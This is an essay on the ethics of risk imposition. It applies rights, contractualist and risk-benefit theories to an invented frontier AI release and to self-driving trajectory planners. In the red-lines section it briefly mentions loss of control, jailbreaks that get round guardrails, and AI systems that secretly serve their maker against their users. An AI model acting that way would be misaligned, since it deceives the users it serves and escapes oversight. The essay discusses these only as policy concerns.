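The managers might answer that they run the same risk as everyone else. Hansson discusses a related legal test, which asks whether an average person would take a precaution if she bore all its costs and received all its benefits. He thinks the test can serve as a warning signal, because something is probably wrong if people impose a risk that most of them wouldn't accept for themselves. But he finds it too lax as a standard of acceptability. Some people are more cautious than average, and most people's willingness to run a risk doesn't entitle anyone to expose the others to it. In the invented case, the managers also get far more in return for their risk than the non-users do.

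The exchange between developers and non-users also isn't much like the one between drivers. A pedestrian who puts up with cars can usually drive one, or at least take a taxi, whereas hardly anyone could release a frontier system. But Hansson's reciprocity doesn't require people to impose the same kind of risk on each other. In his example, a person who never travels by car may have to tolerate other people's driving in exchange for using a smoky wood stove. A non-user of AI may similarly rely on power stations and chemical plants that endanger other people. A developer could use this as a defence, but it would have to explain why a non-user should accept risk from its model in exchange for using electricity.

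Decisions by experts alone would not solve the problem either. In *Seven Myths of Risk*, Hansson lists as a myth the belief that experts should make decisions about risk instead of laypeople. An outside assessor could correct the developer's estimate of 1 in 10,000, but that would not give the non-user any say in whether to accept the risk.

### The same risk on 10,000 people

Now suppose that an attacker could use the system only against the control software of one old dam, and that 10,000 people live in the valley below it. The chance of an attack is still 1 in 10,000, and it would still kill 1,000 people. The expected harm is still 0.1 deaths a year, but each resident now bears

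0.1 ÷ 10,000 = 1 in 100,000 a year.

That is 800,000 times the average risk when everyone alive was equally exposed. The two cases are identical if we describe a release only by the probability and severity of the attack. A regulator that limits individual risk would notice the difference, because a risk of 1 in 100,000 is ten times the FAA's individual limit and lies between the two British nuclear thresholds.

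Hansson's criterion also distinguishes between valleys where the individual risk is the same. Suppose the residents of one valley chose to adopt the system and their hospital depends on it, while the residents of another have no access to it. A limit on individual risk treats both valleys alike. Under rule 5, the developer has a much better case in the first valley, provided its residents get a fair share of the benefits.

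The valley without access is more like the Swedish factory's neighbourhood than the choice between exposing one person and exposing a hundred, because its residents bear the whole risk while the benefits go elsewhere. They would still have this complaint if their risk were ten times smaller, although it would matter less. The preference for exposing a hundred people instead of one does not explain what is wrong in the valley. That preference is persuasive because the example involves a 0.9 probability of death, whereas people often accept a risk of 1 in 100,000.

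It is less clear whether it matters that the residents are identifiable. Societies spend far more to rescue trapped miners than to prevent the same number of deaths among people nobody can name. Hansson finds that hard to defend, since the suffering is the same, though he suggests that we may have special duties towards people with whom we have some relationship. In the valley, we know who is exposed but not which thousand of them would die, so the residents are not quite like the miners. Knowing who is exposed does let the developer deal with them. It can warn 10,000 people, negotiate with them, or pay for new software at the dam, whereas it couldn't ask 8 billion people for permission.

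Money alone might not be enough. At $10 million a life, a resident's yearly risk is worth

1/100,000 × $10,000,000 = $100.

A payment of $100 a year would exactly offset the loss for a resident who accepts that valuation, but a more cautious resident would still be worse off. It would also leave the whole surplus with the developer, which seems inequitable. New software would be better because it would remove the danger instead of compensating residents for it.

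The developer could also make the risk more equal by exposing more people, which is a problem for any test of fairness. If an attacker could choose among a hundred dams, each resident's share of the risk might fall while the expected number of deaths rose. *What is a fair distribution of risk?* (2012) traces this difficulty to a difference between risks and goods. We want to share both fairly, but we want more goods and less risk, and reducing risk can conflict with sharing it fairly. Hansson's requirement that the system benefit each person gives some protection, because extra danger with no extra benefit makes everyone newly exposed worse off. But the requirement doesn't determine how many additional deaths a fairer distribution would justify.

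### What counts as an advantage

When the risk is spread across the world, almost any benefit outweighs it. The average person's risk of 1.25 in 100 billion is worth about an eightieth of a cent a year at the same valuation, so a system that lowers the price of her groceries by one cent works to her advantage. If the system were expected to kill 8,000 people a year, her risk would still be worth only $10 a year, and the system would pass the test if she gained $11.

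If risks and benefits are spread evenly and both are measured by expected value, each person's advantage is the total divided by 8 billion. Rule 4 then permits the same risks as rule 1, which Hansson rejected. His criterion is stricter than ordinary risk-benefit analysis mainly when some people bear more of the risk or get less of the benefit. That is often the case, but the criterion is weak when the risk of a catastrophe is spread evenly.

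Hansson could reply in two ways. First, he isn't committed to measuring a person's advantage by expected value, so a cautious person could reasonably refuse even a tiny share of the risk of a massacre in exchange for a cent. Second, hypothetical retrospection requires the developer to imagine a year in which a thousand people die and it has to defend the release to their families, to whom cheaper groceries would sound like a poor defence. But the second reply relies on retrospection where the test of individual advantage failed, so we are again left with a judgement that has no scale.

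The result also depends on what we count as the system. If it is the single release, everyone who gains nothing from it has an objection, and Hansson's rule becomes nearly as strict as rule 2. Most people benefit overall from modern technological society, so if the system is that whole society, the developer could justify nearly any risk by citing benefits such as vaccines and electric light. A developer might argue for something between these extremes: AI will make medicine better and cheaper, so even a person who never uses a chatbot gains from a society that allows frontier releases.

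Hansson offers some help here because he compares courses of action that could realistically happen. I can't have a town where everyone else must stop driving while I carry on, so the risks and benefits of driving come together. The same reasoning works against the developer if it could release the system a month later, with a safeguard, or to vetted users first. The non-user could then keep most of the medical benefits with less of the risk. In that case, the general benefits of AI justify only the part of the risk that people would have to accept to get them.

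This seems the best way to apply the criterion to a frontier release, though it makes the verdict depend on which alternatives are realistic. A developer facing strong competition may argue that releasing later would only let a less careful rival take the market. It would need evidence for that claim, since nearly every developer could make it. Benefits that might reach the non-user in twenty years also justify the risk less than benefits she already has, particularly if no one is obliged to pass them on.

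### A criterion without a number

Even with these refinements, Hansson's criterion doesn't determine whether the limit should be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* raises this problem for rights theories in general. It argues that a right against risk seems to rule out all ordinary activities unless there is an adequate account of the level at which a risk becomes morally relevant. Hansson avoids that paralysis by allowing mutually beneficial exchanges, so a pedestrian needn't first establish how small the risk from a passing car is. However, he is vague about which exchanges are fair.

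Erman and Möller suggest a defense of criteria that give no precise instructions. Since the 1990s, Sweden has pursued Vision Zero, the goal of no road deaths. The goal is unattainable and doesn't specify what engineers should build, but it led planners to concentrate on making crashes less severe. For example, they built roundabouts, where accidents became more frequent but much less harmful. A developer could likewise pursue an equitable system of risk-taking by looking for people who bear risk without benefit and changing the release to help them.

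The comparison is only partly encouraging, because Swedish planners can count road deaths each year and see whether they are getting closer to zero, while a developer has no similar count of how fair its releases are. If an attack has a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000, the developer will also learn almost nothing about its safeguards from many years without one. It therefore needs some rules that an outsider can check before the release.

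Thresholds can be among those rules. Drivers put one another at risk, and each can reasonably demand that the others obey a speed limit, even if the exact figure is somewhat arbitrary. A driver who keeps to the limit must still watch out for a child at the side of the road. An equitable system could also include a ceiling on the risk to any one person, which would protect the residents of the valley, and a collective ceiling, which would cover the evenly spread catastrophe that the test of individual advantage handles badly. Hansson's criterion doesn't determine either figure, but it does imply that a developer below both ceilings must still show the people it exposes what they gain, why their share is fair, and why it could not have given them the same benefits at less risk.

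## Rights, consent and contract as limits on imposed risk

Hansson holds that a person's right against risk can be overridden when the exposure is part of a fair exchange. Other philosophers who start from rights or agreement set different limits on imposed risk, though most of them also deny that low total expected harm is enough to make an act permissible. Their debate goes back to Robert Nozick, who asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how small a chance of harm can violate a person's rights. If killing someone would violate her rights, would a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing her also violate them, or a 1 in a billion chance?

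### The trouble with a cut-off

Nozick thought that a probability threshold, under which only risks greater than, say, 1 in a million violate rights, did not fit the way people think about rights. In the tradition he had in mind, even "stealing a penny or a pin" infringes the owner's rights (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). That tradition sets no minimum size for a certain harm, so it is hard to see why it should set a minimum probability for an uncertain one. At the $10 million per life stipulated earlier, a 1 in a million risk of death is worth $10, far more than a penny or a pin.

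Without a cut-off, however, almost every action violates someone's rights. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, gives the example of a man who makes toast and so raises his neighbour's chance of dying in a fire by something like one in billions. Making toast plainly does not violate the neighbour's rights.

Smith also describes two cases in which any cut-off gives the wrong answer. In the first, suppose the cut-off is 1 in 500,000. A man has 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, only one of which contains a bullet. He picks one at random, spins the cylinder, aims at his sleeping neighbour's head and pulls the trigger. The chance of death is 1 in 600,000, so the cut-off implies that he has infringed no right. Yet anyone may use force to stop him, the state may punish him, and no amount of fun would justify what he did.

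In the other case, which Smith takes from the philosopher David McCarthy, a man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he tips it into a pond he shares with one neighbour, she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmed. If he tips it into a river, a million people downstream each have a 1 in a million chance. With a cut-off between those two figures, he violates a right by using the pond but not by using the river. Yet if the risks are independent, using the river has about a 63% chance of harming somebody.

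Regulators' limits on individual risk have the same form as this cut-off, so a release that kills 8,000 people a year on average could pass one. A collective limit like the FAA's addresses the river case, but it is hard to derive such a limit from anyone's rights, because no single person downstream has a claim against the total.

### Rights that give way

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, accepts that every imposed risk infringes a right, however small the risk, which is the conclusion defenders of a cut-off want to avoid. He can accept it because he denies that rights are absolute. Suppose a man suddenly falls ill and takes a dose of a drug from his absent neighbour's large supply to save his life. The drug is hers, so he infringes her right, but he may do it. He may not do it for the pleasure of a glass of wine, or if she needs the dose to survive.

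McCarthy bases this on two ideas from Judith Jarvis Thomson, who argued against the claim that all risks infringe rights. One is that an infringement is permissible if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person whose right is infringed. The other is that whoever infringes a right may owe compensation even if the act was permissible. McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by the expected harm to the person who bears it. A drive in the country needs very little good to justify it, and speeding needs much more. Exposing someone to high levels of radiation is normally wrong whatever good it does.

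On this theory, the hypothetical release infringes 8 billion rights, but each person's burden is worth only an eightieth of a cent a year. McCarthy thinks the good must probably be much greater than the burden, and that perhaps at least one person must gain more than the right-holder loses. One patient whom the system helps to cure would satisfy the second condition. If we instead add up the burdens before weighing them, the total is $1 million a year, the same as in ordinary risk-benefit analysis, though the benefits must now exceed it by some margin. So although the theory starts from a right against all risk, its conclusions are close to those of the probability-severity view. The main practical difference is that a developer would have to compensate the victims even if it had been right to release the system.

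Smith objects that this makes rights too weak, since a right that a wish for toast can outweigh gives its holder little protection. McCarthy also has to explain why a man may go for a Sunday drive that puts Jones, who lives near the road, at a 1 in a million risk of death, but may not play Russian roulette on Jones with a million-chamber gun, even if he would enjoy both equally. McCarthy suggests that the roulette player intends to impose the risk, whereas the driver merely foresees it. Smith replies with the case of a man whose toaster is broken and who plays the same roulette because a stranger offers him toast for doing so. This man wants only the toast, but he acts hardly better than someone who plays for the thrill.

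A developer doesn't intend an attack either. McCarthy would count that in its favour, but Smith's example suggests that this matters little if the developer has a trivial reason for imposing the risk. A developer could release a model to save lives or to launch a week before a rival, with the same expected harm and no intent to harm in either case. Smith proposes distinguishing risk as the probability of harm from risk as how normal the harm would be.

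John Oberdiek, whose theory Steigleder summarises, bases the right against risk on autonomy. A person who walks among hidden traps has fewer safe paths than she thinks, even if she never steps on one. According to Oberdiek, risks narrow our options in the same way, whether or not we know about them. Steigleder objects that roadworks also close off paths, but they violate nobody's rights if the holes are visible and there is a safe way round, so a trap matters because of the danger of injury. Oberdiek's account suits the valley below the dam, where staying at home is less safe than the residents believe. It fits the worldwide risk less well, because the release doesn't take away a safer option.

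### Dangers the agent can control

Steigleder also thinks that everyone has a right not to be exposed to a risk of serious harm without sufficient reason, and that everyone has, within limits, a right to do things that put others at risk. He therefore classifies risks by whether a general ban or a general permission would do more damage to people's rights. A risk is generally permitted if a general ban would restrict people's freedom too much, and generally prohibited without a special justification if a general permission would endanger people too much.

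The permitted risks include those of moderate, temporary or fully compensable harm. Someone with a bad cold need not isolate herself completely, though she should not sneeze on people. Some risks of death to individuals are also permitted, provided the agent can control them. Steigleder thinks driving qualifies because an attentive driver who follows the rules can be sufficiently certain of not killing a pedestrian who also follows them. The permission depends on this care, so an inattentive driver loses it.

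The invented release is among the prohibited risks because its developer can't control what an attacker does and nobody can compensate the dead. Steigleder also prohibits risks that seem controllable but would affect a great many people if they materialised. The danger must be one that a reasonable person would have to take seriously, but its probability needn't be known precisely. His example is a man who picks up a pistol without knowing whether it is loaded, aims it at someone and pulls the trigger. The man acts wrongly even though the pistol turns out to be empty.

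There are three ways to justify a prohibited risk. The people exposed can consent to it, more important rights can take priority in an emergency, or the risk can be "normatively inevitable", meaning roughly that it belongs to a social practice without which everyone's rights would be less well protected. Steigleder adds that society must insure the people who are harmed, with those who benefit more contributing more, and that a practice can't expose some people to risk merely to improve other people's opportunities.

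This requires considerably more of a developer than a threshold does. The developer would have to show that the non-user is safer overall because of the practice the release belongs to, for example because the same technology detects epidemics early. Better products for other people would not be enough. Steigleder admits that the criterion is easy to misuse, and a developer could describe a commercial launch as a contribution to everyone's right to life. For catastrophic risks, he would rather have too much precaution than too little, unless the precaution itself risks a catastrophe.

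### What each person could reasonably reject

Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is permissible if it is allowed by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A person may reject a principle only because of what it does to someone in her position, and her rejection is unreasonable if every alternative would burden someone else much more. We therefore compare individuals' complaints one at a time and don't add them up. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, illustrates this with a choice between killing Bob and letting ten million people suffer slight discomfort. Bob's complaint is stronger than any one of theirs, so killing him is wrong.

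Contractualists disagree about when to measure a person's complaint against a risk. On the ex ante view, which the philosopher Johann Frick defends, we measure it before anyone knows the outcome and discount the harm by its improbability. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, reports Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about a thousand will die.

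Suppose that there were only one child, Ann, and that on a scale from 0 for death to 10 for full health, life with a paralysed leg scores 8. The riskier vaccine then has an expected value of

0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99,

so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose it. The same is true of every other child, and we could tell the parents of those who died that we had done what was best for each child at the time.

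That is a good argument, but it doesn't transfer directly to the invented release. Every child stands to gain from the vaccine, whereas some non-users gain nothing from the AI system. When people's interests conflict, the ex ante view compares the strongest complaint on each side. A user's complaint about losing a useful product outweighs a non-user's complaint about a 1.25 in 100 billion chance of death, so the release is permissible, and it would still be permissible if it killed 8,000 people a year on average.

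Frick sees a similar difficulty. In another of his examples, we can spend money either on rescuing one trapped miner or on making the mine safer, which would cut each future miner's risk of death from 3% to 1%. With a thousand future miners, choosing the rescue leads to twenty more deaths on average, but the trapped man still has the strongest complaint. Frick concedes that some number of expected deaths must outweigh his complaint, and that contractualism can't explain why without another principle.

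Rüger's objection is that the ex ante view gives too much weight to ignorance. He imagines a villain with 26 hostages in glass boxes, who makes us choose between a shot that kills the person in the one weak box and 25 shots that leave the others slightly but permanently disfigured, at 9.5 out of 10. If we can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that we must spare her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one, and the expected values for each are

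one fatal shot: 25/26 × 10 = 9.62

25 other shots: 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 = 9.52.

On the ex ante view, we should now let the villain kill the person in the weak box. Rüger sees no reason why the colour of the glass should matter, and thinks contractualists have again allowed small harms to be added up.

A developer benefits from the same ignorance. If it learned that any attacker would strike one particular town of 50,000 people, each resident's risk would rise from 1.25 in 100 billion to 2 in a million, a factor of 160,000, even though the system had not changed. Frick's defence of acting in ignorance assumes that identifying the victims would be a greater burden than we can reasonably expect anyone to bear. A developer who could easily identify the likely victims, and chose not to, could not use this defence.

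### Complaints after the event

On the ex post view, we imagine that the harm has happened and don't discount it for being improbable. Endörfer discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm when part of an aeroplane falls on him. Each of ten million people under the flight paths has a 1 in a million lifetime risk of such an injury. We don't know who will lose an arm, but we can be almost certain that someone will, and that person's complaint is greater than a passenger's complaint about missing a holiday. So on this view flying seems wrong. The usual objection to the ex post view is that it would prohibit far too much.

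Endörfer answers that compensation can reduce the complaint. If $500,000 fully makes up for Jeb's injury, he can no longer reject a principle that permits flying and requires compensation for the injured. The ex ante view does not easily explain why he should get that money. Paying everyone under the flight paths 50 cents in advance has the same expected value as compensating the injured afterwards, so a rational, risk-neutral person would prefer $1 in advance. But it would be callous to tell Jeb after his injury that he had already had his dollar. By the same reasoning, the developer could pay everyone alive an eightieth of a cent a year, $1 million in total, and owe nothing to the families of a thousand dead people.

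No payment makes up for death, so Endörfer accepts that the ex post view prohibits many practices, unless stopping them would cause more deaths. Ambulances may speed, for example, if doing so saves more people than it kills. He suggests that perhaps planes should not fly over houses at all.

After the invented attack, a thousand people would have the strongest possible complaint, and no user's convenience could outweigh it. Endörfer, however, gives the victims a veto only if the harm is foreseeable, meaning that the chance of at least one person suffering it is near one. Here that chance is 1 in 10,000, so the ex post view need not forbid the release. When harm is not foreseeable in this sense, he allows contractualists to discount complaints after all, but they disagree about how.

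He also says that harm is foreseeable when each of n people faces a risk of about 1/n. The two definitions roughly agree for falling debris, because the accidents are independent, but not for a single catastrophe. If the attack would kill 10,000 people instead of 1,000, the expected number of deaths would be one and each person's risk would be 1/n, but the chance that anybody dies would still be 1 in 10,000. If we go by the chance of at least one death, the ex post view bans a practice that will almost certainly kill one farmer but gives no veto against a 10% chance of killing a million people. That seems backwards for frontier AI, where the worst harms would probably come all at once.

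A contractualist could reply that we should judge a general principle rather than a single release. If companies made a thousand such releases under the same rule, the chance of at least one attack would be about 10%, and 30,000 releases would raise it to 95%. But then the answer depends on how many future releases we count.

Two other proposals try to avoid the choice between the views. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* discounts complaints by the objective risk rather than by the decision-maker's uncertainty. This should help with the opaque boxes, since it is already settled who is in the weak one. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, would count both the harm people suffer and the risks they live with. In the invented case, that would add 8 billion very small complaints to a thousand very large ones, but it would not determine how much to discount the large ones.

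### Asking for consent

Consent would avoid many of these puzzles, since a person who freely accepts a risk has much less to complain about. But if everyone exposed must actually agree, each person has a veto. The Stockholm resident, for example, could keep strangers from driving there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that citizens could then block one another's plans. Even in the valley below the dam, where the developer could hold a meeting with the 10,000 residents, one of them could refuse or demand a fortune for agreeing.

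Steigleder counts an agreement as consent only if it is informed and voluntary. He doubts that an employer may expose workers to dangerous chemicals just because they prefer the job to unemployment, particularly if the employer could make the work safer. Similarly, people who accept a risk from AI because they see no way to avoid it have not clearly consented. A user who accepts the terms of service agrees at most on her own behalf.

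The alternative is to ask what people would agree to under fair conditions. John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi both imagined people choosing a social order without knowing what position they would have in it. Harsanyi's choosers assume that they are equally likely to be anyone, so they maximise expected utility. Rawls's choosers have no probabilities to use, so they make the worst position as good as possible. Neither theory was designed for a single product launch, but if we apply them to one, Harsanyi's choosers accept the invented release if its benefits exceed its expected harm. Rawls's choosers would consider the thousand people who die in the attack, but they would also have to consider any patients who die because the release never happened.

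So we can't find out what people would consent to without first deciding how they should treat risk, which is what we wanted consent to tell us. A developer who claims that the public would accept its threshold if people understood the benefits has a similar problem. The claim may be true, but it is about what is reasonable, and the public has not agreed to the threshold.

### Red lines

Some people think certain AI risks are unacceptable however small a developer estimates them to be. In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines campaign asked governments to agree on enforceable limits. The Future Society, a think tank that co-launched the campaign, ran a discussion with 76 experts from 16 countries at the Athens Roundtable in London that December. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, published by the think tank, lists seven areas in which participants proposed red lines,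 including biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, and human rights. The participants did not fully agree on the specific lines.

The Future Society describes red lines as thresholds of unacceptable risk. If that means a risk threshold of zero, no developer could comply, and even everyday activities would fail, because no evidence can show that the probability of a harm is exactly zero.

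A red line makes more sense as a rule against a kind of act. One proposal would ban any AI system that can launch a nuclear weapon by itself. An inspector can check whether a system has this ability without estimating how likely the system is to use it. The rule resembles a ban on low-risk Russian roulette, which applies however much the player lowers the risk by adding empty revolvers.

Other proposals also set thresholds, though they don't call them that. Participants wanted to keep a system off the market if it could shift beliefs on a scale that threatens the autonomy of a large proportion of users, which requires someone to decide how large that proportion must be. They also discussed a ban on AI systems that improve themselves, but noted that developers already use AI to improve AI, so any limit would be arbitrary. Nozick raised the same problem for thresholds of probability rather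 than capability.

A rule against helping people to build biological weapons is somewhere in between. It names an act, but according to The Future Society, no guardrail on a large language model can fully prevent jailbreaks, the tricks users employ to get round it. Regulators must then either ban every model with the relevant knowledge or tolerate some rate of failure. If they choose a rate, they have set a threshold, though it limits the model's behaviour and not the number of deaths.

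The red lines also need different justifications. Endörfer describes a man who points a six-chambered gun with five bullets at people's legs, pulls the trigger, and pays full compensation to anyone he hits. This is wrong whatever the sums, because of how he treats people. A similar argument supports the proposed bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or secretly serve their maker against their users. It works less well for the bans concerning weapons and power grids, where people object mainly to the size of the possible disaster. If size is the reason for a ban, probability can't be entirely irrelevant, and banning even the remotest chance needs a further argument, for example that nobody can trust the probability estimates. As Smith notes, even Nozick, who came close to treating rights as absolute, made an exception for averting a "catastrophic moral horror".

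### Is a frontier release part of ordinary life?

The standard objection to strict rights against risk is that they would forbid driving, cooking and nearly everything else. Developers can likewise argue that if we tolerate a small risk of death from a neighbour's car, we should tolerate a far smaller one from a model that helps millions of people.

Nozick suggested that mining, trains and driving differ from low-risk roulette because they have value for society and are a normal or important part of people's lives. Smith is unconvinced, arguing that making toast would be just as acceptable if hardly anyone owned a toaster, and that playing roulette on strangers would still be wrong if it were a cherished tradition. If Smith is right, neither the familiarity of AI nor the novelty of frontier models affects whether developers may impose risks on others.

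The objection is persuasive because a ban on all risk would leave everyone unable to act, but a ban on one release would only stop one company from selling one product for a while. Its users would lose something, perhaps a great deal, but they could still do everyday things such as driving to work. Someone using a toaster can also watch it, whereas a developer who publishes a model's weights, the files needed to run it, can't take them back or supervise how people use them.

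Using AI may well be part of ordinary life now. Developing it may be too, in the sense that an economy that tries out new technology seems to serve most people better than one that doesn't. Steigleder makes a similar point about financial markets, which a developed economy needs even though they put bystanders at risk. But he adds that this doesn't justify every risk people take in those markets, and AI's general value likewise doesn't justify every release.

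## What automated driving shows about the framing

Any workable theory of risk has to let people drive, and philosophers have mostly said only that a careful driver may put a pedestrian at some slight risk. Engineers who write software for self-driving cars need a more exact rule for comparing paths, because every path the software could choose makes some people on the road safer and others less safe. Driving therefore helps show what the probability-severity view can decide by itself and what people have to add to it.

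### Where Germans would put the car

Krügel and Uhl showed people in Germany a picture of a self-driving car travelling between two other vehicles, and let them move it left or right in 99 steps. They told participants to assume that a collision was very unlikely, that driving closer to a vehicle made hitting it more likely, and that everyone involved in a collision would die. Red bars under the other vehicles showed the probability of hitting each one. The probability of a collision was lowest when the self-driving car was in the middle, and rose exponentially as it moved to either side.

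Since every collision was fatal, severity depended on how many people were in each vehicle. A participant who cared only about avoiding collisions would leave the car in the middle. Someone who also cared about severity would move it away from the fuller vehicle, making a collision more likely but less deadly. Each participant saw one of 29 such scenes.

On average, people moved the self-driving car away from the fuller vehicle, and further when the numbers were more unequal, but the shifts were small. With nobody in the self-driving car, raising the ratio of passengers by one (from 2:1 to 3:1, for example) added about 2.3 steps to the distance, so going from 1:1 to 5:1 added about nine steps out of 99. In some scenes with the fuller vehicle on the right, the average position did not differ significantly from the middle. Krügel and Uhl suggest that this may come from the German rule that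 drivers in a traffic jam must leave an emergency lane next to the far left lane.

Participants who had to imagine sitting in the self-driving car chose much the same positions. They left the middle to protect a larger group of strangers, although this raised their own chance of dying. In earlier studies, where the crash was certain, people had preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers whatever the harm to others. Perhaps, as Krügel and Uhl think, people are more willing to accept a small risk for others than certain death, but the participants in this survey faced no real danger.

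The shifts don't seem to come from confusion. In a follow-up, 51 participants had to find the safest position for themselves, and on average they put the car almost exactly in the middle. However, only 1,807 of the 4,104 people who started the main survey answered both control questions correctly, which they had to do to finish it. The original sample was representative of Germany, but people who found the task hard are missing from the results.

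The survey is decent evidence that people take both probability and severity into account. It doesn't show that they multiply the two, because Krügel and Uhl compared the chosen positions with the middle of the lane rather than with the position that would minimise expected deaths. Nine steps could be more or fewer than would minimise expected deaths, depending on how steeply the probabilities rise.

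Participants also seem to have considered something besides probability and severity. They gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one person in it, although the difference was statistically significant only when the vehicle on the other side held four or five people. A cyclist's greater vulnerability can't easily explain this, since any collision killed everyone involved. Krügel and Uhl point out that one could justify the extra room by the lower risk that cyclists impose on other people.

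Krügel and Uhl suggest that an algorithm trained on the judgements of a representative sample could help build an "aggregate consensus". But averaging people's judgements does not produce agreement among them. If half the population wanted the car ten steps to the left and half wanted it ten steps to the right, the average would be the middle, which nobody chose.

### A cost function with three terms

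Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, proposed a formula for choosing a car's path. For each possible path, the software estimates the probability p of a collision with each road user and the harm H that the collision would do to that person. Harm runs from 0 to 1, and the software estimates it from physical quantities such as mass, speed and angle of impact. Multiplying the two gives the person's risk, R = p × H. The path then gets a cost,

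J = w₁ × (total risk) + w₂ × (inequality) + w₃ × (greatest harm),

and the car takes the path with the lowest cost. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ say how much each term matters. There is also a discount for dangers further in the future, which the car has more time to avoid.

Total risk is the sum of everyone's R, in other words the expected harm of the path.

Inequality is the sum of the differences in risk between each pair of people, so it is zero if everyone bears the same risk. Minimising inequality alone would be a terrible way to choose a path. Geisslinger and colleagues give the example of a choice between a path that certainly kills two people and one that gives a single person a 1% chance of a very slight injury. A car that minimised only inequality would take the first path, because both people would bear the same risk.

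Greatest harm is the worst injury that anyone could suffer on the path, however unlikely. Including it gives priority to the worst-off, but using it alone can also lead to the wrong choice. If one path carries a 1% chance of one death (harm of 1) and another is certain to do harm of 0.99 to everyone in a crowd, minimising the greatest harm means injuring the crowd.

Geisslinger and colleagues conclude that the formula needs all three terms, but they leave the weights open. An invented example shows how much the weights matter. An empty self-driving car is approaching a cyclist from behind, and another car with one person in it is close behind in the next lane. The self-driving car can pass close to the cyclist, swing wide or brake.

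| Path | Cyclist's risk | Other driver's risk | Total risk | Inequality | Greatest harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 1% × 0.8 = 0.008 | 1% × 0.2 = 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.8 |
| Swing wide | 0.75% × 0.8 = 0.006 | 3% × 0.2 = 0.006 | 0.012 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Brake | 1% × 0.5 = 0.005 | 5% × 0.2 = 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

The car's choice depends on how the terms are weighted, even when the probabilities and severities stay the same. If only total risk counts, the car passes close to the cyclist. If inequality gets the same weight as total risk, the weighted sums for passing close, swinging wide and braking are 0.016, 0.012 and 0.020, and the car swings wide because that sum is lowest. If all three terms get the same weight, the sums are 0.816, 0.812 and 0.520, and the car brakes, although braking has the highest expected harm.

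The greatest-harm term has such a large effect here because it is not multiplied by a small probability. With the other two weights at 1, giving this term a weight of 0.03 is enough to make the car brake. Giving all three terms equal weight is therefore a strong moral choice, even though it sounds neutral.

A defender of the probability-severity view could avoid the problem of weights by holding that only total risk matters, but the view doesn't require that. Two people could accept every figure in the table, agree that both quantities matter, and still want the car to take different paths.

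### A planner with a risk threshold

A year later, *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) turned the formula into working software and added a maximum acceptable risk. The program generates many possible paths and calculates the risk each one poses to each road user. It may choose a path above the maximum only if there is no acceptable alternative. For example, a car that could overtake a group of cyclists only by exceeding the maximum has to stay behind them.

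This is a risk threshold used as an upper limit. The planner still chooses among the paths below the limit by weighing speed and comfort as well as risk. It must sometimes exceed the limit, because a moving car has to go somewhere even if every path is too dangerous. A developer with a finished AI system rarely faces such a choice, since it can usually wait another month to release the system.

Geisslinger and colleagues built a risk threshold into software, but they don't say what its value should be. They think the present safety of human drivers is a first indication, but that the public will probably demand a good deal more from machines. Although their field has plentiful accident data, they want a social consensus among all road users to determine the threshold and the weights.

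They tested the ethical planner, with equal weights, in 2,000 simulated traffic scenes against a "selfish" planner that minimised only its own car's risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. They compared the 100 highest risks that each planner produced for each group of road users. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner exposed its own car to similar risks and other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much lower ones. Both planners that considered risk made everyone safer than the standard planner did.

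These results suggest that protecting strangers may leave a car's passengers only slightly worse off. The evidence from simulated crashes is weaker. Pedestrians and cyclists suffered similar harm in those crashes under the ethical and selfish planners, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute partly to the small number of accidents. The simulated road users also didn't react to the car.

### Who created the danger

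The 2022 planner also has a term for responsibility, which the simulations did not test. If a pedestrian runs into the road against the rules, the software gives less weight to the risk to him. The idea draws on Kauppinen's *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, which argues that people who knowingly create a dangerous situation should bear more of the risk.

Kauppinen imagines three students racing each other home from a party. They jump over a wall in front of a truck, and the driver can avoid them only by steering onto the footpath, where a man called Sven is walking. Minimising deaths would mean steering at Sven. Kauppinen thinks that would be wrong, because the students' fun created the danger and Sven did nothing to cause it. He thinks directing the danger at the students would not violate their rights, though he doesn't say they deserve to die.

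In a second story, three marathon runners end up in front of a car because misleading signs gave them good reason to think the road was closed. Kauppinen thinks the driver should steer towards the one man on the pavement in this case. If he is right about both cases, probability and severity alone can't determine what the driver should do, since they are the same in both. A critic could reject the first verdict and say that three lives count the same however those people came to be in danger, but would then have to accept that Sven should die because of the students' race.

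It matters how we put responsibility into a formula. Suppose the truck's software considers only total risk and multiplies each student's risk by 1 − r, where r is his share of responsibility. It spares Sven only if

3 × (1 − r) < 1,

so r must be above two thirds. With ten students, it would have to be above 0.9. Geisslinger and colleagues keep r below 1, so that the car never stops caring about anybody, which means that a large enough crowd of reckless people would always outweigh Sven. For Kauppinen, responsibility normally takes precedence over minimising harm, though he allows exceptions, for example to avert a catastrophe.

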